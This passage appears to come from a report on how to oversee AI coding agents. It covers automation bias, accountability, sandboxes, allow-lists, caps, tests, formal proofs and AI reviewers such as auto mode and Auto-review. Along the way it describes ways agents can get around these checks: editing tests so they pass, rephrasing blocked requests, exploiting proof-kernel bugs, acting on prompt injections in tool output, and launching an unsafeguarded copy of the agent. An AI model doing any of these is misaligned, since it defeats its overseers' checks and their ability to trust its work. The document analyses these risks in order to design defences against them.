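After the trials, the students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who gave higher ratings had made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong directives. This fits the effort claim, but the students' experience of the task may have shaped their ratings.

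In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether responsibility changes behaviour, again with students and a simulated flight task. Students made accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The effect depended on what people were accountable for, so an organisation that holds reviewers accountable for the length of the queue should not expect the same benefit.

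*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a related result from 52 students in a simulated combat task, where a mistake meant firing on their own side or failing to identify an enemy. Students made more identification errors with a decision aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but there was no such difference among students who were accountable.

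Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Accountability imposed by the experimenters did not significantly affect the pilots' performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

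One explanation for the difference is that pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences, so an experimenter can add little, whereas the students had nothing at stake until someone gave them a reason to care. If so, adding a senior engineer's name to an approval log would affect that engineer's reviews less than adding the name of someone paid by the hour to click through prompts would affect theirs. The finding about felt accountability comes from an analysis the researchers made after seeing the data, and the pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more conscientious in general. An employer could try to hire such people, but telling reviewers that they are accountable would not necessarily make them feel it.

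Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared. So a reviewer's own account of what they checked is weak evidence, and a log of which files and diffs they opened is better.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that only some forms of accountability produce more careful thought. People think hardest when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose view they don't know. This effect is strongest when that person also cares about accuracy and how the decision was made, is reasonably well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it, and those who find out only after committing themselves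 that they will be questioned tend to defend what they did.

Ordinary approval prompts meet few of these conditions. The user knows that the manager wants the work finished. Usually nobody asks about an approval unless something breaks, and then the questions are about the outcome. An organisation could come closer to meeting the conditions by telling reviewers in advance that each week a colleague will pick a few of their approvals, before the outcomes are known, and ask what they looked at. This suggestion is an inference from research on other tasks, and nobody has shown that the practice raises the catch rate for agent actions.

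Reminding people of their responsibility is easier, but the results are poor. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 hiring experiment in which 93 participants used a computerised dashboard to choose between candidates. *Check the Box!*, the paper on the experiment by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues, reports that participants who were warned about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who were reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not.

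In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka again found that information about how the system fails helped more than a reminder of duty. Neither an order to verify every directive nor the word "Verify" beside each one made a significant difference. Students who learned which errors people tend to make with automated aids, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce. Adding a second crew member did not help either, although that person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and so was not a dedicated reviewer.

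### A signature does not ensure reading

Several countries have required the partner who leads a company's audit to sign it in their own name, which offers a test of accountability outside the laboratory. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that after the United Kingdom introduced such a rule in 2009, auditors qualified more of their reports, companies made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that can disguise their profits, and audit fees rose. The rule took effect during a financial crisis, so some of the change may have had other causes.

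American audit firms have had to name the lead partner in a public filing since 2017, but the partner does not sign the report personally. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared affected audits with suitable control groups and found no reliable improvement in quality. Signing may have a stronger effect than being named in a database, or American partners, like the pilots, may already have had regulators and clients who knew who they were. The auditing evidence gives the effort claim some support, but an audit partner signs after several weeks of work, which is very different from a reviewer of agent actions clicking after 3.5 seconds.

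Lawyers also sign what they file, and American federal courts treat the signature as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. Many have still filed papers that cite cases an AI model invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

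Charlotin's database includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose. In a copy from May 2026, 18 of the 50 most recent entries list a lawyer as the user of AI and 28 list a person representing themselves. Several of the remaining entries concern people whose job is to judge others. A Canadian court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. The entry for a Georgia case lists both a prosecutor and a judge. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it.

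The losses can be large. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reports sanctions of more than $100,000 against one lawyer in a federal court in Oregon. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal against a murder conviction in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. The client in such a case has even more to lose than the lawyer.

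A signature can also come from someone with no real opportunity to read. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct. The local lawyer said the filing had reached him at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors anyway. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two only. Courts can adjust the blame afterwards in this way, but the false citations had already gone in under three lawyers' responsibility. (Reviewers who take the blame for things they could not control are a problem in their own right.)

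It is hard to tell whether the penalties deter anyone. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Penalties became harsher as the numbers fell, which is consistent with deterrence, but Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Charlotin also does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The cases show that a professional with a licence at stake may sign without reading, but not how often this happens, because the database leaves out lawyers who check every citation and delete the false ones.

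Checking whether a cited case exists needs no special judgement, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that does it. A tool with no reputation at stake can therefore catch errors that accountable people let through. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and the database includes many errors of that kind too. Specialist software does not fully solve the problem, because UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that draw on real documents. The library also describes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and that their citations are accurate. Skitka's students did no better when they were told to verify, so such a rule probably works only if someone checks whether filers have complied.

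### What a track record is worth in open source

Open-source software projects constantly have to decide whom to trust, because anybody can send them a pull request, a proposed change to the code. AI agents have made pull requests much easier to produce but not much easier to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they handle pull requests written largely by AI. Of the respondents, 77.8% reported that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

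Survey respondents rated what makes such a pull request credible when it comes from a newcomer. A professional response to the first round of feedback was highly or extremely influential for 82.4% of them, and evidence of testing for 81.2%. An active profile on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, mattered that much to only 23.4%, and a stated intention to keep contributing to 21.3%. One plausible reason is that AI has made the older signals easy to produce. A fluent description used to suggest that the contributor understood the change, but now the most common reason to put off a review, chosen by 64.9%, is a vague or generic AI-generated description.

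On this evidence, reviewers care more about how a person behaves in the current review than about general reputation. This does not show that reputation is worthless, because the question concerned newcomers, who have no history with the project, and an active profile elsewhere is a poor substitute for three years of good work in the same code. History still counts for about a third of respondents (33.1%), who would hold a newcomer they suspect of dropping off AI-written code to a stricter standard than an established contributor. The answers are also self-reported, and what people say they do can differ from what they do at the end of a long queue.

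Many reviewers want a person to be responsible for the code. Before they start reviewing, 41.8% look for evidence that a known human will maintain it, and 32.2% check for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent said the point was to review the submitter's work, not the model's output. Rahman and colleagues also cite research that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance and 74% required human involvement.

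Each contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a sign-off line in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add that line. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate line can name the AI tool used.

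The rule cannot ensure that the submitter reads the code, just as a signature could not ensure that the lawyers read their citations, but it gives maintainers a person to question. If that person cannot explain the change, or sends three bad ones in a row, the maintainers know to be suspicious of their next submission. An agent is poorly suited to this role because its developer may replace the model while keeping the same account name.

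Vouching systems go further and check the person before anyone looks at the code. Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released one called Vouch in 2026. Newcomers can take part in the activities a project restricts only after someone the project trusts vouches for them. Members can also denounce people to keep them out, and projects can use one another's lists. This is attractive at high volume because a single decision covers every later contribution, but for the same reason a wrong decision does more harm.

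A good record shows how a person behaved while building it. It is much better evidence about carelessness, which is hard to hide for years, than about bad intentions. In the xz Utils attack, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to this widely used compression software for more than two years and became one of its maintainers, then hid a backdoor in releases published in early 2024. An engineer at Microsoft discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins had become slightly slow.

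Selection also harms honest strangers. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but only 1.7% of the changes. A project that shuts them out loses little code at first, but it also turns away people who might later become maintainers. Another study they cite estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without the pressure from AI-generated contributions.

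All of this concerns people who write or submit changes. The selection claim also requires that a record can identify good reviewers, and a reviewer's record is harder to judge. Others can inspect a bad contribution directly, but they can't detect a bad approval until the harm appears and someone connects it to the approval.

### Reputation can reward speed, and blame can reward refusal

Because missed harm is hard to see, an organisation may judge its reviewers by what it can see, such as how quickly they answer. Suppose two reviewers each read 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The careful reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request, catches 8 of the harmful ones and stops 300 harmless ones. The fast reviewer spends 5 seconds on each, catches 1 harmful request and stops 30 harmless ones. Suppose also that each harmful action that gets through has a one in ten chance of being discovered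 and traced to the reviewer.

| | Careful reviewer | Fast reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 83 | 14 |
| Harmful actions missed | 2 | 9 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 300 | 30 |
| Chance that no miss comes to light | 81% | 39% |

The fast reviewer has missed nine out of ten harmful actions and still has a 39% chance of a spotless record. Colleagues have had 300 reasons to complain about the careful reviewer and 30 to complain about the fast one. A manager who relies on complaints and turnaround times will probably promote the wrong person. Day's account of Cigna describes this kind of pressure. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance arises whenever delay is easier to notice than missed harm.

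An organisation can correct for it by punishing misses severely, but this creates the opposite problem. In the earlier signal detection example, 1% of requests were harmful and a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer's best policy was to catch 84% of harmful requests and stop 16% of harmless ones. If the reviewer fears dismissal, so that a miss feels ten times worse to them than it is for the organisation, the same formula moves their criterion from 0 to about −1.15. They then catch 98% of harmful requests but stop 56% of harmless ones.

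Out of 10,000 requests, this reviewer stops 14 more harmful actions and nearly 4,000 more harmless ones. The organisation would accept about 1,400 false alarms to stop those 14, so the fear does more harm than good. The reviewer is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so a higher catch rate after a new penalty does not prove that people are checking more carefully.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the danger is real. David Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania who faced a high risk of malpractice suits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests that patients did not need. In the same survey, 42% said they had cut back their practice in the previous three years, including by avoiding patients with complicated problems. These figures may be too high, because the doctors were reporting their own behaviour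 and some may have wanted to protest about high insurance costs at the time.

Blame can distort decisions without making people more cautious. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people held more accountable often work harder and decide better, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. A reviewer who expects an auditor to ask why they overruled the tool has a reason to follow it even when it looks wrong. Agreeing with the tool is easy to defend afterwards and requires little reading, as is true of refusing everything.

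### Asking whether the task was a good idea

Effort and selection both help a reviewer decide correctly whether an action is safe. A reviewer with good judgement can also ask whether the action should be taken at all. For example, an agent may delete exactly the branches the user named, with full permission and no technical error, when it would have been better to keep them all until the next release.

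Maintainers routinely make decisions of this kind. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research on contributors whose pull requests were never merged. Common reasons were that the change duplicated other work or did not fit the project's direction, neither of which is a fault in the code. In their own survey, one respondent wanted to ban unsolicited pull requests because it is now too easy to add features the project does not need. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written code without much thought, 38.1% of respondents would ask the person to discuss the issue before submitting code. Maintainers can then turn down a bad idea before anyone has to review the code for it.

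Many reviewers also wanted more than passing tests before accepting a change. Rahman and colleagues asked how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had already passed the project's automatic checks. For a refactoring, which reorganises code and is meant to keep its behaviour the same, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written version but only 19.7% an AI-written one. The question about AI always came after the question about humans, and its wording differed slightly, so the true gap may be smaller. The distrust may also be excessive, but it still shows what reviewers think the tests leave out, such as side effects that nobody wrote a test for and the reason for making the change.

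Developers expect this division of work to last. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. In their written answers, many expected AI to handle routine defects and style while people concentrate on architecture and on what the software is for. 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to spend less. Dorner and colleagues add that the tools taking over part of the evaluation cannot bear responsibility. The survey is weak evidence that people will remain better at architecture, because it records expectations and AI systems have improved a great deal since it closed in November 2025.

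A more durable advantage of human reviewers is that they know things nobody has written down. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents complained of having to give an AI unspoken project knowledge "over and over again". The user may know that the finance department is about to replace the system the agent is repairing, or that the manager who asked for the work has changed her mind. An AI reviewer can weigh such facts once it has them. People also have the authority to change the goal, since it is usually theirs or their employer's.

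A reviewer who has the right to judge an agent's proposal may end up adopting the agent's judgement if they see the proposal first. BrainFacts describes a study of radiologists who worked with an AI system. When the system gave a wrong result, accuracy at detecting cancer fell from around 80% to about 22% among inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists. Among very experienced ones it fell from nearly 80% to 45%, so expertise only partly protected them from errors in cases they would mostly have got right alone.

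Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses the term "unowned judgment" for cases where an AI system shapes a decision and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye's example is academic peer review, where a reviewer who submits an AI model's objections to a paper is formally responsible for them but may be unable to say why they are right. Ye sees no problem with using a model's objection if the reviewer has examined it, agrees with it and can defend it. Records of who used which tool cannot distinguish between these two reviewers. The machine learning conference ICML detected some reviewers' AI use with hidden prompts and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break its AI rules, but this did not show which judgements the reviewers could have defended.

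In a position paper, Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, answer a challenge and take charge of correcting mistakes. The paper does not test the idea. Requiring all that for 720 requests an hour would be hopeless, but it would be possible for the decision to start a task. For example, before an agent deletes any branches, its user could have to explain in a sentence or two why they should go. The user may then realise that the only problem was a cluttered list, which could be solved by hiding the old branches instead of deleting them.

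## Replacing review with fixed limits, tests and proofs

An organisation can ask a user to explain each task, but not each of the hundreds of commands an agent may run to complete it. For the commands, it makes sense to install fixed checks first, because fatigue doesn't affect them and their verdicts are predictable, although they apply only the rules somebody wrote. They also reduce the load on reviewers. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the sandbox left only 720 for anyone to review.

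### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

The operating system usually enforces a sandbox. When a program started by the agent tries to open a file or connect to another computer, the system checks the attempt against the sandbox's limits and blocks anything outside them. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's default settings let the agent read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but give it no network access. These limits apply however a command is worded, so a script with an innocent name is restricted in the same way as an obvious deletion. If the sandbox has no flaws, nothing the agent runs can change a file outside the chosen folder or send data over the network.

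The agent can still do damage within the limits. It can ruin the project folder, or write a faulty program that causes harm only after a person installs it on a live system.

Permissions set similar limits on services outside the agent's machine. It is safer to give the agent its own account, with fewer rights than the user's, than to let it use the user's account. The agent could then read a calendar but not change it, or create branches but not delete them. But permissions are often too coarse for the task. An email service may have a permission for sending mail but none for sending it only to colleagues.

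Someone has to choose these limits and adjust them when they block ordinary work. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's AI reviewer, recommends changing the sandbox first if too many mundane actions need review. For example, it is better to add a scratch folder to those the agent may edit than to have a reviewer approve the same request repeatedly.

### Lists of allowed and forbidden actions

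An allow-list lets matching actions run without a prompt and stops everything else. It is a safer default than a list of forbidden actions, which lets anything that doesn't match run. If the writer forgets an entry on an allow-list, the user gets an extra prompt, but if they forget one on a list of forbidden actions, the organisation may lose a database.

Coding agents often match a rule against the first words of a command. OpenAI suggests precise entries such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests, and warns against entries such as "python". A command that begins with "python" can run any program, including one that deletes files. Even a narrow entry can allow more than it seems to, because "cargo test" runs whatever code the tests contain, and the agent may have written those tests.

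Forbidding commands by their wording has a related weakness, because different commands can have the same effect. In Git, the most widely used version control system, "git push origin --delete old-feature" and "git push origin :old-feature" delete the same remote branch. A short script could delete it without using either command.

Many users write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows some shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic does not specify whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active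 users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about half of that group did, or roughly a quarter of all active users.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that switches prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure includes both careful and careless behaviour, since someone may click "don't ask again" on a harmless command. The 25% of interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off are a clearer sign of carelessness, although some of those users may be working in a sandbox where this is reasonable.

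OpenAI's own staff behave similarly. Trębacz and colleagues detected "a sizable minority" of internal users who allow every command that begins with "python", though they give no percentage. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. These users work at an AI company, so they probably aren't doing this because they don't understand the technology. A broad rule removes many prompts at once, and its downside appears only if something goes wrong.

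A rule like this has the same effect as a reviewer who approves everything, but it leaves no record of hasty clicks for a manager to notice. Organisations can easily use a script to find such rules in configuration files, and they can also override the rules. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, ignores any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code until the user leaves that mode.

### Caps, delays and undo

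A spending cap does not depend on anyone recognising a bad purchase. It limits the total loss, provided people also consider how long a problem could continue:

greatest loss = cap per day × days until somebody notices × number of agents with their own cap

Ten agents that can each spend $200 a day could waste $60,000 if someone checks the statement every 30 days, or $14,000 if someone checks it weekly. To get the same reduction with monthly checks, the organisation would have to lower each agent's daily limit to about $47.

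Rate caps limit how often an agent can do something, much like the automatic limits trading firms place on share orders. They work only if they count the right thing. A limit of 20 emails an hour still allows one email to 40,000 customers, which a limit on recipients would prevent. Caps also don't prevent purchases or messages that stay within the limit but aren't worthwhile.

A cap can also apply to refusals. The current open-source version of OpenAI's Codex interrupts the agent's turn after the AI reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. This prevents an agent from rephrasing a request over and over until the reviewer approves it.

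Delays and undo give people time to correct a mistake. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes, and a server can keep deleted files in a bin for 30 days. Until that time runs out, anyone with the right access can reverse the action. The period has to be long enough for the people who would notice the mistake. A bin that keeps files for two weeks does not help a colleague who is away for three weeks. The agent must also not be able to empty the bin, and someone should occasionally practise restoring files from it.

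Undoing an agent's action does not take back information that has already left the organisation. The organisation can change a leaked password, but it cannot erase what a recipient has learned from a message.

### Test suites

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. A passing suite is useful evidence, but it only shows that the program gave the expected answers on the inputs tested. Those are usually a tiny share of the inputs a program could receive, since there are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs alone.

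Passing tests are unreliable evidence if the agent can edit them, because it can make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer. The organisation can keep important tests where the agent has no write permission. If the tests have to change along with the code, a reviewer without time to read everything should read the test changes first.

Tests are also poor at finding mistakes that nobody thought of. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs that break an implicit rule about how software should work. For example, if an online shop applies a discount twice, the program does not crash and the price looks plausible. Only someone who had thought about combined discounts would have written a test for it. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. Language models can therefore help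 find bugs that tests miss, although their results are less predictable than those of a fixed check.

Code can also pass every test and still be unwanted by the maintainers. An unnecessary feature or a duplicate of an existing function will not make a test fail, but it adds code that people must maintain for years. This helps explain why many practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted more than passing checks before they accepted AI-written changes.

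### How a proof checker works

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not only those somebody chose to test. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are too many steps for a person.

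Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Each step must be an accepted starting assumption (an axiom), apply a definition, or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. For example, Lean builds whole numbers by repeatedly taking "the next number", and its definition of addition says that a + next(b) = next(a + b). A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 can then go as follows:

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = next(3) = 4

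A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. This check is mechanical, even if finding the proof took years of ingenuity. The result does not depend on how the proof was found or whether whoever found it is trustworthy.

Proofs are an attractive replacement for reading AI-generated code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says he would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. If the AI hallucinates a step in the proof, the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

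A person still has to check what the proof establishes and what it assumes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well formed, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, but a statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because an AI could prove it and the result would look like a success.

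### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than two years to read at one line per second for 40 hours a week. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after answering four questions.

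The first was whether the Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement takes up one line of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It says that the zeta function equals zero only at points with real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that line and the definitions behind it.

Dozens of people then confirmed that the code compiles. Next, two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proves with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement, and both showed an exact match. Finally, several proof checkers, including some that third parties wrote in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

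Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author could declare a difficult claim as a new axiom, and the kernel would accept whatever followed from it. One checker, con-leche, checked the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80.

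The community used several checkers because a kernel can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs, and links to two reports from August 2026 on flaws in Lean's official kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent and the software that runs it works correctly.

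An agent told to prove something might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) of not having seen an agent try this without being asked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends stricter checks for them. The community's checkers worked on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that could not run code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checkers.

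The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case because its statement is short and experts had already checked it. By contrast, in a formal proof that Xena describes, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At the time of the post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of one important family of groups. The post also found that around 38 of 290 Lean files that OpenAI released with mathematics papers do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI had never claimed that they did, but a reader who knew only that a file had passed Lean could easily think that the paper's main theorem had been proved.

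### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same method works for software if people can state mathematically what the software should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

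The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the expected result of each test into a claim that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote proofs for 239 test programs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof system, checked them. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also fixed some bugs.

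No practical number of tests could establish this, and attackers commonly use memory errors to break into software. But the proofs cover only a simplified model of a computer, which runs one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and only the parts of each library that the test programs use. They also show little about whether the output is right. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could still meet a requirement that it never crash.

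Another project shows the strength and limits of such proofs. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved properties of it in Lean, according to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*. A later test, quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs.

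Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells help with this, but the bugs in the zlib project support their argument.

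### Why an email has no specification

A specification is an exact statement of what counts as correct. A complete specification for sorting a list is that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Most agent actions have only a partial one at best. Suppose an agent writes to a customer about a late delivery. A program can check that the address belongs to that customer, that the order number exists and that there is no attachment. It cannot check by a fixed rule whether the apology will make the customer angrier, whether the promised date is realistic, or whether the sales manager wanted to telephone first.

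Some of those questions depend on facts that no computer has recorded. Others depend on what people want, which they may not know until they see the draft. Keles makes a similar point about software, comparing a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what the engine must do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat.

A partial specification is still useful. Before an agent pays an invoice, a fixed check can require the amount to match an order and the supplier to be on an approved list. This prevents many wrong payments, and a person can then consider whether the company should have ordered the goods.

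### Which fixed checks would have saved the branches

In the earlier example, an agent that was supposed to "clean up old branches" tried to delete several from a shared server. Different fixed checks would have affected that command very differently.

| Fixed check | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | Fails until somebody allows it |
| Server rule that the agent's account cannot delete branches | Fails, however the agent words the command |
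| Rule against commands that contain "--delete" | Fails, but another wording may work |
| Cap of three deletions per session | Three branches disappear |
| 30-day bin on the server | All matching branches disappear, but people can restore them |
| Test suite | All matching branches disappear and no test fails |
| Rule that only merged branches can go | Branches with unmerged work survive |

The sandbox would only have turned the deletion into a request, which a tired user might approve. The server rule is stronger because no prompt appears for the user to accept. Its drawback is that a user who wants the remote branches gone must delete them personally or ask an administrator.

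Allowing the agent to delete only merged branches may be the best compromise. A branch is merged once its changes are part of the project's main version, and deleting it then loses little more than a label. Git's ordinary delete command already applies a similar check to local branches, but Git has no such check for remote ones. An organisation could add one with a short script that the agent must use for deletions. The script would block the deletion of a branch that a colleague keeps for a customer on an earlier release, if that branch contained fixes that the main version lacks.

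The script would sometimes be too cautious. Some teams squash a branch's changes into one commit when they merge it, and Git may then not recognise the branch as merged. A person would have to decide what to do with those branches. The script also could not tell whether the user meant to include remote branches, but a wrong guess would no longer destroy a colleague's work.

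## Replacing the human reviewer with an AI reviewer

Unlike the deletion script, a language model can read the user's request and compare it with the command. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review do this for the companies' coding agents. As of Claude Code version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

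### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules settle most actions before they reach the AI reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, edit files inside the project, and do whatever the user's narrower allow-rules cover without review. Everything else goes to the AI reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. When Anthropic described the system in March 2026, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

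The reviewer works in two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows run immediately, while those it blocks go to a second stage, which receives the same input and reasons in writing before giving the final verdict. Since most actions pass the first stage, Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only where there is some sign of danger.

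Under its instructions, the reviewer first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logging and sending internal data to outsiders. It then looks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. Organisations can change the rules and list the servers they trust.

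Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool output from the transcript before the reviewer gets it, leaving the user's messages and the agent's actions. The explanations might persuade the reviewer to allow something it should block. Tool output might contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider has planted in a file or web page to redirect the agent. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. In the branch case, the reviewer would have the request to "clean up old branches", the command that listed the remote branches and the command to delete some of them, but not the list itself.

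The drawback is that the reviewer cannot always tell where the agent got a name or a number. When Anthropic tried including explanations and tool output, the reviewer did worse on actions that went further than the user wanted. It missed the fewest harmful actions when it saw only the actions, but it also blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After repeated blocks, the user takes over, or the program stops if there is no user to ask. An agent can also delegate part of its task to a second agent, which would treat the assignment as a user's request. The reviewer therefore checks the assignment when the first agent hands it out, and checks the second agent's actions again when the results come back.

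### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. It replaces the person who answers requests to go beyond the sandbox with an AI reviewer, but leaves the sandbox itself unchanged. According to OpenAI, the main triggers for review are commands that need wider permissions, network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the allowed folders, certain calls to connected apps and visits to a new website. Actions the sandbox already permits run without review.

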